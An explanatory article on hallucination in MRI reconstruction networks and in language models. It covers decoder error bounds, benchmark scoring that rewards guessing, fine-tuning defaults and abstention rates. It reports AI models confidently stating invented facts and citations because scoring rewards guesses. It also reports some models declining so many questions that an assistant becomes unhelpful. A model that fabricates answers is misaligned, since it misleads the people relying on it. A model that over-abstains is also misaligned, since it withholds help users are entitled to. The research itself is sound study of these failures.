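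Both conditions concern the decoder's accuracy on x + d, which is a different image from the patient's. The two-pixel model meets them because it returns (5, 5) whenever the truth is (5, 5). Since it cannot distinguish (9, 1) from (5, 5), being right about patients with (5, 5) makes it wrong about the patient with (9, 1). Developers can therefore look for hallucinations without knowing a particular patient's true image. They need a known image that the decoder reconstructs accurately and a second plausible image with almost the same measurement.

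The true image and the output of a consistent, realistic decoder both belong to the feasible set, so they can't be further apart than its diameter. The largest diameter over all possible measurements therefore limits how large a hallucination any such decoder can produce. This limit holds only if the list of plausible images includes the true one. If developers assume that the two pixels never differ by more than 2, the feasible set runs from (6, 4) to (4, 6) and the limit is 2.8, but the actual error for the patient with (9, 1) is 5.7.

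Iagaru and colleagues also prove that false details are unavoidable for decoders with properties that developers usually want. The result applies to a decoder with realistic outputs if either its output hardly changes when the noise changes, or it is consistent and all its outputs for a given measurement lie close together. Such a decoder hallucinates on at least one possible patient, for any size η up to half the diameter of the feasible set.

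In the two-pixel example, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are 14.1 apart, so any image the decoder returns differs from at least one of these two possible patients by more than 7. Because the output looks realistic, that difference is a realistic false detail. A very stable decoder has the same problem. Noise can make two patients' measurements identical, so a decoder whose output barely changes with noise of that size also can't distinguish the patients.

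In the theorem, these details are "small" compared with the feasible set, so a "small" detail in the example can be 7 on a scale of 10. The theorem proves that a patient exists for whom the decoder is wrong, but it doesn't establish how common such patients are. They may be one in ten or one in ten million.

A decoder can avoid the theorem's conclusion by returning a wide spread of different images, or by giving up realism and returning a blurred average. Either would be a partial form of abstention. Iagaru and colleagues saw something like this blurring in a program that sharpens satellite pictures. Its errors were close to the theoretical minimum, which suggests that its outputs lay near the middle of the feasible set and that it was in effect avoiding sharp images. The remaining option is to take more measurements, which shrinks the feasible set.

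### Invented digits and vanishing cysts

To test the theory, Iagaru and colleagues shrank and blurred images of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12 and trained a network to restore them. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. When the small images contained no noise, the network restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the 1s, 3s and 4s. No two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same small image, so each small image still identified its original, and leaving three digits out of the training data had little effect.

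The network began producing false digits when noise was added. The most similar small images in the collection are only 0.2 to 0.4 apart by the researchers' measure of distance, so noise of 0.3 can make two different digits indistinguishable. Networks trained with that much noise produced some false digits, and networks trained with noise of 0.6 produced more. In one case, a handwritten 4 came back as a clean 9 because more than one digit fitted the input and the network had not been trained on any 4s.

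The researchers also tested a standard network for MRI reconstruction on brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection, simulating a scan at eight times the normal speed. They took a detail from one patient's scan, such as a cyst near the middle of the brain, removed the part of it that the fast scan would record, and blended the rest into another patient's scan. The altered scan looked realistic and the cyst was still recognisable, but the network's reconstruction did not show it. If a real patient had that cyst, the fast scan would lose it. The reconstruction also did not show the changes when the researchers added or erased blood vessels in this way. Another abnormality, labelled as a mass, changed a great deal when they removed its recorded part, so the fast scan does capture much of it.

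The researchers repeated the procedure automatically by swapping the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, between different patients' images. After filtering, 1,686 pairs of images with nearly the same measurement remained. The network's error on whichever image in a pair it reconstructed less accurately was rarely as low as the theoretical minimum, but it was of the same order of magnitude. Its output usually matched neither image.

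These are constructed cases. The researchers simulated a scanner with a single receiving coil, while the fastMRI scans come from scanners with several. The eightfold acceleration is also far higher than that of the clinical scan described below. The experiments show what can go missing at that speed, but they don't measure how often it does.

### Tumours that depend on the training mix

The two-pixel model favoured equal pixels because its training images had them. Cohen, Luck and Honari showed the same effect with brain tumours in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018). They trained networks to turn FLAIR MRI images into T1 MRI images, which show the same brain with different contrast. A hospital might use such a translation to avoid a second scan.

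Some of these networks learn without matched pairs of images from the same patient. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish translated images from real T1 images, and the translator is trained to make them harder to distinguish. The translated images therefore have to resemble the real collection as a whole. Suppose that 20 of 100 FLAIR images contain a tumour but 60 of 100 real T1 images do. A faithful translator would produce 20 images with tumours, and the discriminator could learn that tumour-free images are more likely to be translations. A translator that added tumours to 40 images of healthy brains would match the real proportion, making its images harder to distinguish from real ones.

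Cohen and colleagues varied the share of tumour images in the training data of an image-translation model. The model added tumours to healthy brains when the share was too high and removed real ones when it was too low. Developers who know their training mix can predict the direction of this error, but a doctor who sees only the translated scan cannot notice it.

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists this kind of training among the causes of invented features. The researchers advise against converting some types of scan into others. A PET scan shows activity in the body and a CT scan shows its structure, so turning one into the other requires information that the original scan doesn't contain, and hallucinations "must be expected".

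Networks that do learn from matched pairs can have a milder form of the same incentive. For a program that sharpens CT scans, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, used the loss

loss = (squared difference from the true scan) − 0.001 × log(probability that the discriminator takes the output for a real scan)

The first term, a squared error, favours a blurred average of the scans that fit the input. The second term penalises blur because real scans are sharp, which pushes the network towards a single sharp scan that may not match the patient's anatomy.

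### False findings from a clinical scanner

Hospitals already use neural networks to reconstruct images from fast MRI scans. Siemens Healthineers, a scanner maker, sells a set of such tools called Deep Resolve. One of them, Deep Resolve Boost, reconstructs images from scans that skip part of the usual measurement.

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes false damage in a scan of a 30-year-old man's hip at the university hospital in Bern. The team scanned the joint twice in one session, once conventionally in 3 minutes 3 seconds and once with Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning reconstruction method, in 2 minutes 3 seconds. The conventional images showed an intact joint. The accelerated ones showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse defect in the cartilage at the top of the thigh bone. The false damage appeared in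 at least eleven consecutive images, which a radiologist would ordinarily take as a sign that a finding is real.

The report covers one patient, and the two scans differed in more than the reconstruction. The accelerated scan also had finer resolution and took one measurement instead of averaging two, so its raw data contained more noise. The case therefore shows a failure of the whole fast protocol, and how much the software contributed is uncertain. Bosbach and colleagues ask for access to the training data because they cannot otherwise tell which bodies and diseases it includes. They wonder, for example, whether a tool trained on adults works equally well on children.

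A larger study of Deep Resolve Boost, by Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, compared accelerated brain scans with standard ones. As quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, it found good or fair image quality in 94.5% of cases, and quality that matched or exceeded the standard in 95.7% of sequences (scans with a particular setting). But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, which are features produced by the imaging process rather than the patient, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The outlines of some important regions, such as the hippocampus and brainstem, were less clear.

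Iagaru and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that hallucinations are not rare. That reads a little too much into them, because an artefact can also be an obvious streak or shadow that nobody would mistake for anatomy. Some of the artefacts were clearly deceptive, though. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations confirmed that nothing was there.

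### Errors that look like anatomy

Granstedt and colleagues propose defining a hallucination in medical devices as a plausible error, so whether an artefact deceives anybody is central to their definition. A hallucination is impactful if it makes the device perform worse at its task, and benign if it has no significant effect. An error that is obvious, or that users can trace to a known fault of the device, is not a hallucination, however much harm it does.

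Under this definition, whether an error counts as a hallucination depends on the user and the task. An invented feature that fools a patient but not a radiologist is a hallucination only for the patient. The task matters because a false spot in an irrelevant corner of the image rarely changes the treatment. Granstedt and colleagues accept this subjectivity and do not specify how plausible an error must be. This makes hallucination rates hard to compare between devices, but it focuses attention on the errors that get past the people who are supposed to catch them.

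Radiologists know the faults of conventional scanners and what causes them. A metal implant produces streaks, and a scan from too few angles produces lines across the image, but neither looks like an organ. If a smoothing filter has blurred a lesion, the radiologist can turn the filter off. A neural network's errors can look like organs because it learned from images of organs. Granstedt and colleagues show a CT scan that a network enlarged from a version with a quarter of the resolution. The enlarged scan contained two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop, and a false spot that looked like plaque. Both errors could be detected only by comparing it with the original scan, which a hospital using such a tool would not have.

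They conclude that a device could harm more patients even if it makes fewer serious errors. In an invented example, an old scanner causes ten serious errors in a thousand scans, and radiologists catch nine. A new scanner causes four, but they are so plausible that radiologists catch only one, and three errors reach patients instead of one.

The FDA researchers and Iagaru and colleagues disagree about what causes hallucinations. Granstedt and colleagues call them intrinsic to methods based on neural networks. Iagaru and colleagues attribute them to the missing measurement, and the limits they derive apply to any decoder, including older ones with hand-written rules. The FDA's own work supports the broader view, since Kc and colleagues also detected hallucinations in the output of a conventional method without learning, though neural networks make the false details look more convincing.

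The two groups' findings about stability can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Granstedt and colleagues link hallucinations to instability, where a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the image. They report that adding noise during training makes networks more stable but somewhat reduces their performance. Iagaru and colleagues prove that very stable decoders also hallucinate, and that training with noise does not prevent this. An unstable decoder may turn a speck of noise into a lesion, and a very stable one may treat the faint trace of a real lesion as noise.

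### What faster scans are worth

Hospitals accept these risks because slow scans also have drawbacks. Haller (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, lists the benefits of faster scans as greater patient comfort, shorter waiting lists, lower costs and fewer artefacts from movement. A patient who cannot lie still for a full scan will spoil it, so slow scans can produce flawed images too. UCLA Health (2025) reported in its own newsletter that waits for an appointment fell to about a quarter of their usual length at clinics that used the new protocols.

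Comparisons of image quality mostly favour the fast scans. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* had four neuroradiologists rate 113 pairs of fast and conventional sequences from 26 patients, without knowing which was which. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a study by Altmann and colleagues of 211 people, 79 of whom had a confirmed stroke. Fast and conventional scans were interchangeable on most measures, and the doctors were more confident in diagnoses made from the fast ones.

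Ratings like these cannot settle whether the details are real. A hallucination looks right by definition, so a sharp false image can earn a high score and make a doctor more confident. With Deep Resolve Boost, quality was acceptable in nearly all cases, but most sequences had new artefacts. Studies of how well readers detect a known disease are more informative. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) asked three readers to examine scans of 47 patients and found that a sharper reconstruction helped them detect tumours that had spread to the brain. But a study of one disease can miss false details that resemble another.

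### Checking a reconstruction

The simplest check is whether the image is consistent with the raw data. According to Siemens Healthineers' *Deep Resolve* page, Deep Resolve Sharp, a sister tool of Boost, ensures this consistency throughout the reconstruction. The check rules out details that contradict the measurement, but details that the measurement doesn't register can still pass, just as (5, 5) matched the sum of 10.

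Another check is to produce several reconstructions of the same scan and see where they differ. This works with generative models, whose randomness lets them return a different image each time. Suppose one in ten training images with a sum of 10 had unequal pixels, and the model reproduces this share. The probability that twenty reconstructions include at least one unequal image is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. For an abnormality found in one in a hundred matching images, the probability is only 18%. If the training data contained no unequal images, all twenty reconstructions will be (5, 5), and their agreement will look like certainty. Iagaru and colleagues warn that scores based on such agreement can present hallucinations as high-confidence features.

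The researchers' own method looks for ambiguity in data instead of in the model's outputs. A program searches a collection of real images for two that fit the patient's measurement. If it finds them, no decoder can guarantee an error smaller than half the distance between them, and a radiologist can look at the pair and judge whether the difference matters. The collection has to be large enough to contain such pairs. Among more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, even the closest pair had measurements too different to confuse, so the search gave no warnings. The researchers had already shown with the pasted cyst that ambiguity exists, so the lack of warnings means only that the collection is too small. The search worked on satellite pictures after they cut 179 of them into more than 160,000 small patches.

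A radiologist can also use the pasting technique by hand to check whether a cyst could be hidden at a particular place in a scan. This requires a precise mathematical description of the measurement, which must also be linear, meaning that the measurement of two images added together is the sum of their measurements. Someone must also first consider that a cyst might be there.

Kc and colleagues at the FDA developed a test for use before a tool reaches patients. Their method, sFRC, needs a full scan of the same patient as a reference. It cuts a small patch from the reconstruction and the same patch from the reference, and splits each into wave patterns from coarse to fine. For each level of fineness q it computes how well the two agree:

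FRC(q) = Σ a·b* / √( Σ|a|² × Σ|b|² )

Here a and b are the strengths of the patterns at that level in the two patches, written as complex numbers, and b* is the complex conjugate of b. A value of 1 means the patterns match apart from an overall factor. Agreement normally fades at the finest levels, where noise dominates. If it falls below a set value at a coarser level than it should, the program flags the patch for an expert to examine. Comparing small patches keeps the correct parts of an image from masking a local error, as they can in a score for the whole image.

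The team applied sFRC to two networks that enlarge CT scans fourfold. One was trained on smooth-looking scans and the other on sharp-looking scans. The test data were 188 images from one patient, each in a smooth and a sharp version, which gave 12,032 patches per version.

| Network | Trained on | Patches flagged, smooth scans | Patches flagged, sharp scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRGAN | Smooth scans | 451 (3.7%) | 787 (6.5%) |
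| SR-WGAN | Sharp scans | 502 (4.2%) | 901 (7.5%) |

Kc and colleagues attribute the first row to unfamiliar inputs, because the network did worse on sharp scans, which it had not been trained on. The second row makes that explanation doubtful, because the other network also did worse on sharp scans even though it had been trained on them. Sharp scans contain more fine detail, and shrinking them by a factor of four destroys more of it, so a larger gap in the input would explain both rows.

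The counts only approximate the rate of hallucination. They depend on thresholds that the team set using hallucinations it had marked in five images from the same patient, and the method missed some invented patches that it caught in neighbouring slices. The counts are still much more informative than an overall quality score for comparing networks or types of scan.

sFRC needs a full scan, so it cannot check a fast scan if the patient has had no other. A doctor who doubts a fast scan can order a conventional one, which took a minute longer in the hip case. False damage like that in the hip case may well lead a doctor to do so, but a doctor has no reason to order another scan when the reconstruction has erased a cyst.

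## Language models asked for facts their training data barely covered

Unlike a fast MRI scan, which leaves out measurements that a correct image depends on, a question such as "When was this person born?" is complete. When a language model answers it with the wrong date, the gap is usually in its training data, which mentioned the birthday once or not at all.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

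### Why the default answer is a date

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict each next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and by using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The pretraining loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that occurs. After the words "was born on", that text is nearly always a date. The model can learn a person's birthday if the training data mentions it hundreds of times. If the data never mentions it, the model can infer almost nothing about the date from the name, and it gets the lowest loss by spreading its probability across all the days of the year.

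Suppose that 1% of the answers to birthday questions in the training data are "I don't know" and the rest are dates. For a person it has never encountered, a well-fitted model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1% and each of the 365 dates about 0.27%. If the model picks its answer according to these probabilities, it gives a date 99 times in 100. It has learned to answer with a date by default, but it picks the date arbitrarily and is almost always wrong.

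More training text does not help a model supply a missing fact, such as a person's birthday, unless the text contains that fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labelled photographs, but no program can learn to predict the pets' birthdays, even from photographs labelled with them, because nothing in the picture is related to the date. Spelling is more like telling cats from dogs, which is why large models rarely misspell words.

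### Judging a statement and writing one

Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors do not depend on predicting one word at a time or on any particular kind of network. They compare writing valid text with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

Their setting contains a finite set of plausible texts, which divides into valid texts V and errors E. The training data contains only valid ones. The test for the easier task is an even mix of texts from the training distribution and errors drawn at random, and the classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as this classifier: accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise reject it. The theorem then relates the two error rates:

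share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test, so each one has a weight of 1/(2|E|). If the classifier accepts an error, the model must generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. Valid texts that the classifier rejects have a similar effect. The model gives each of them very little probability, so if it produces low-probability texts as often as the training distribution does, most of the low-probability texts it produces must be errors.

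The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from meeting that condition. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster predicts a 30% chance. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if the two frequencies differed, scaling the probabilities of those texts up or down would reduce the loss.

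For birthdays the model has never seen, the bound is almost exact. Suppose the training text always gives a date, so each person has one valid answer and 364 wrong ones. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date and misclassifies the 50% of test examples that are valid. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

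### Facts that appear exactly once

Applying this to a whole body of text requires knowing how many facts are missing from it. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of a sample that consists of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. If 20 million of 100 million birthday mentions concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions would concern people who have not yet appeared.

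Kalai and colleagues use this estimate to bound how often a base model states false facts. With N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. For a calibrated model with s = 20% and N = 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18%. With a million examples, it drops to about 8% because the estimate is less certain. With a thousand, the formula gives no useful minimum.

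The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many other facts the data left out. A model could memorise every fact it saw once and still have an error rate as high as the bound, so the result doesn't imply that models fail on those facts. Country capitals appear repeatedly in training text, so s is close to zero for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theorem assumes that the answers are random and unrelated, so knowing one person's birthday does not help predict another's. It also assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact has one correct answer and can be written only one way, and that users' questions cover people in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where the data contains mistakes, facts can be written in several ways, or users' questions differ from the training text.

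In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found experimentally that hallucination depended on calibration and on the share of facts seen only once in training, but the strength of each effect varied widely with the type of model, its size and the data. The bound therefore helps developers predict which kinds of facts a base model will get wrong, but they can't use it to reliably estimate a particular model's hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns also reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model to assign more probability to facts it had learned well.

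### Scoring that rewards a guess

Post-training could, in principle, eliminate these errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is unavoidable only for calibrated base models. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, made the same point about post-training in a talk on the paper, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

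"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models guess when they don't know a fact partly because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

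*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, reports how two small OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and did not answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors.

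Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). An answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

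Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty in advance, and that the main benchmarks should use such penalties instead of leaving them to separate tests for hallucination. In the *Nature* version they call this an open rubric. When they told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. It answered 21.8% of the questions correctly, slightly more than o4-mini under the same instruction. Correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and errors by 55.9, or nearly ten additional wrong answers for each additional correct one.

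### How far the argument reaches

The theory of rare facts does not explain some known hallucinations. Language models often invent references to scientific papers, although a real paper's title tends to appear many times, on its author's website, in publication databases and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues accept that the share of titles seen only once should be low, and suggest that neural networks are worse than a database at storing titles. This is consistent with their theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, so a low share of facts seen once does not guarantee a low error rate.

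*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, uses the source of the training text as its only standard of truth. If a model learns from Wikipedia, any statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a true one. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by dividing texts into valid ones and errors from the start, but it does not specify who decides which is which.

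The claim about benchmarks is harder to test. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not separate the two by experiment. The trial with GPT-5-mini partly separates them, since the model's knowledge stayed the same and only the stated scoring changed. It shows that an instruction can change how often a trained model guesses, but it does not show whether benchmark scores made earlier models guess. OpenAI's own summary says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on accuracy, so accuracy cannot be the only thing that guides a developer's choices.

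Giving models a search engine reduces hallucinations, but a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues also concede that open rubrics have a weakness, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could learn to follow the stated penalty in tests and still guess too often in ordinary conversations.

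### Learning a default from unfamiliar examples

If a benchmark can reward guessing, so can the data and rewards that developers use in post-training. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found an early sign of how this works. When a fine-tuning example asks about something the base model has already learned, the model can reduce its loss by drawing on that knowledge. When the example asks about something unfamiliar, it has no such knowledge to draw on. It can still reduce the loss by learning which responses usually go with unfamiliar questions:

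blind guess = the single distribution of responses with the lowest total loss over all unfamiliar examples

This guess does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would give this guess whenever it was asked an unfamiliar question, much as ordinary neural networks tend towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs.

The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They measured how unfamiliar a trivia question was by having the base model answer it 12 times and counting the wrong answers. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on data that differed only in the responses attached to unfamiliar examples.

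One experiment trained two models on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. For the first model, the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and its predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved towards 25% for each. For the second, those answers were half B and half C, and its predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C. Both models still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions.

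In an experiment with trivia questions, a model trained on the correct answers to every question answered familiar questions mostly correctly but made more errors as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" as the label for every unfamiliar example, increasingly gave that reply as questions became less familiar. A third had just as many "I don't know" labels, assigned without regard to familiarity, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Developers therefore have to attach refusals to questions that the base model cannot answer, and they may have to choose those questions again if they change the base model.

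Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The team awarded 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version and scored 0 in the other. A random guess among four letters scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. The models learned to guess under the first rule and to abstain under the second. In the terms of the later paper by Kalai and colleagues, the second rule sets a confidence threshold of 60%, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.5 times the reward for a correct one.

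Relabelling is harder for long answers, which mix familiar and unfamiliar details. Developers can instead train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and use its scores for reinforcement learning. But a reward model also falls back on a default when it scores unfamiliar claims. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data mostly have high scores, it gives such claims high scores too, and the language model is trained to make more of them. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model on the base model's own answers, which were mostly false on unfamiliar subjects and therefore had low scores. They compared it with a standard reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that gets different facts right.

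| Training method | True share of stated facts, biographies | True share of stated facts, plots of books and films |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model that scores unfamiliar claims low | 64% | 80% |

The last method produced fewer false statements without reducing the number of true ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the model trained only on example texts described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the last method gave a less detailed but nearly correct description, calling it a series of short films featuring puppets.

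Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. They also fine-tuned each model for a single task, so the results may not carry over fully to a general assistant. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later, so the outcome depends on the amount of training as well as the labels.

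### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) later found a default of this kind in a commercial assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the network's internal activity down into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. One group of features, active by default when a user asked a question, led the model to reply that it could not answer.

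When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the famous name activated features for known people and answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, which are active by default, and the model answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, the "can't answer" features stayed active and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, or suppressed the ones behind the refusal, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

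This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. Recognising the name was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, although the model had not reliably learned which papers were his. The same fault could help explain why invented references are so common, since people often ask for publications by well-known authors.

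The interventions are good evidence that these features control whether the model answers. But the researchers examined only a few questions in one model, and their method uses a simplified copy of the network that leaves some of the network's activity unexplained. They had a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the Karpathy example, refusal depends on how familiar the subject is instead of on whether the model can recall the particular fact, and developers would have to correct this.

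### Error rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It contains 6,000 questions from six fields, including law, health and software, which models have to answer from memory. The prompt, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero.

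Scores have risen quickly since then. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. The next table shows the same calculation for two models from earlier in the year, using Artificial Analysis' figures for GPT-5.5 and its later figures for Claude Fable 5.1.

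| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The comparison is rough because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain the improvement. Between the two Claude models, correct answers rose by 12 percentage points and wrong answers fell by 12, while the share without a full answer did not change. Claude Fable 5.2 makes fewer errors mainly because it recalls more facts. When it cannot recall a fact, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

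Artificial Analysis calls the figure in the last column the hallucination rate. The lowest on the current leaderboard is 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next with 8%. A model with little knowledge can get a low rate by declining most questions, so the rate is hard to interpret without the share of correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is not among the three highest, the lowest of which is 64, so with a 4% hallucination rate it can have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. It may trail Claude Fable 5.2 partly because it declined questions it would have got right and partly because it has less knowledge.

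### Correct answers lost by abstaining

In other comparisons, a model that abstains more often seems to give no fewer correct answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and both gave responses that matched the facts for 38.8% of subjects. Llama abstained much more often, and its hallucination rate was 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. But three other models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined to answer about half the questions or more, which the paper describes as too many for a useful assistant.

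Comparing a model with itself shows the tradeoff of abstaining more clearly. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This catches many inventions because a guessed date tends to change between attempts, as the guesses at Kalai's birthday did. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the paper's scores.

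| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Errors avoided for each correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | about 2 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | about 4 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | about 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | about 3 |

All four models gave fewer correct answers with the check, so a benchmark that counts only correct answers would rate the safer version of every model as worse. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check is worthwhile once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a correct one. A pharmacist would want the check, though someone using a chatbot for a pub quiz might prefer the version without it.

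Even with the consistency check, between 9% and 20% of the answers were wrong. Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more, but with a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points and no check, all four still scored below zero. Each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

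## Chat assistants given questions with missing information

The question about Adam Kalai's birthday was complete, but the models lacked the fact needed to answer it. In other cases, users of chat assistants ask about a subject on which the model has plenty of information, but they often leave out something the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone, a steroid, per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't mention its weight.

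### Ambiguous and incomplete requests

An ambiguous request has more than one reasonable reading, each with its own answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. An incomplete request has one clear meaning but omits a fact that the answer depends on, such as the dog's weight.

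A developer can check a question for ambiguity by looking for competing answers. In Tang and colleagues' method, a model lists possible answers, writes a more specific question to fit each one, and then answers those questions anew. If two different answers remain, the assistant should ask which one the user wants. The method finds only interpretations the model has learned, so a model that has learned about only the 2016 film will find one answer and no ambiguity.

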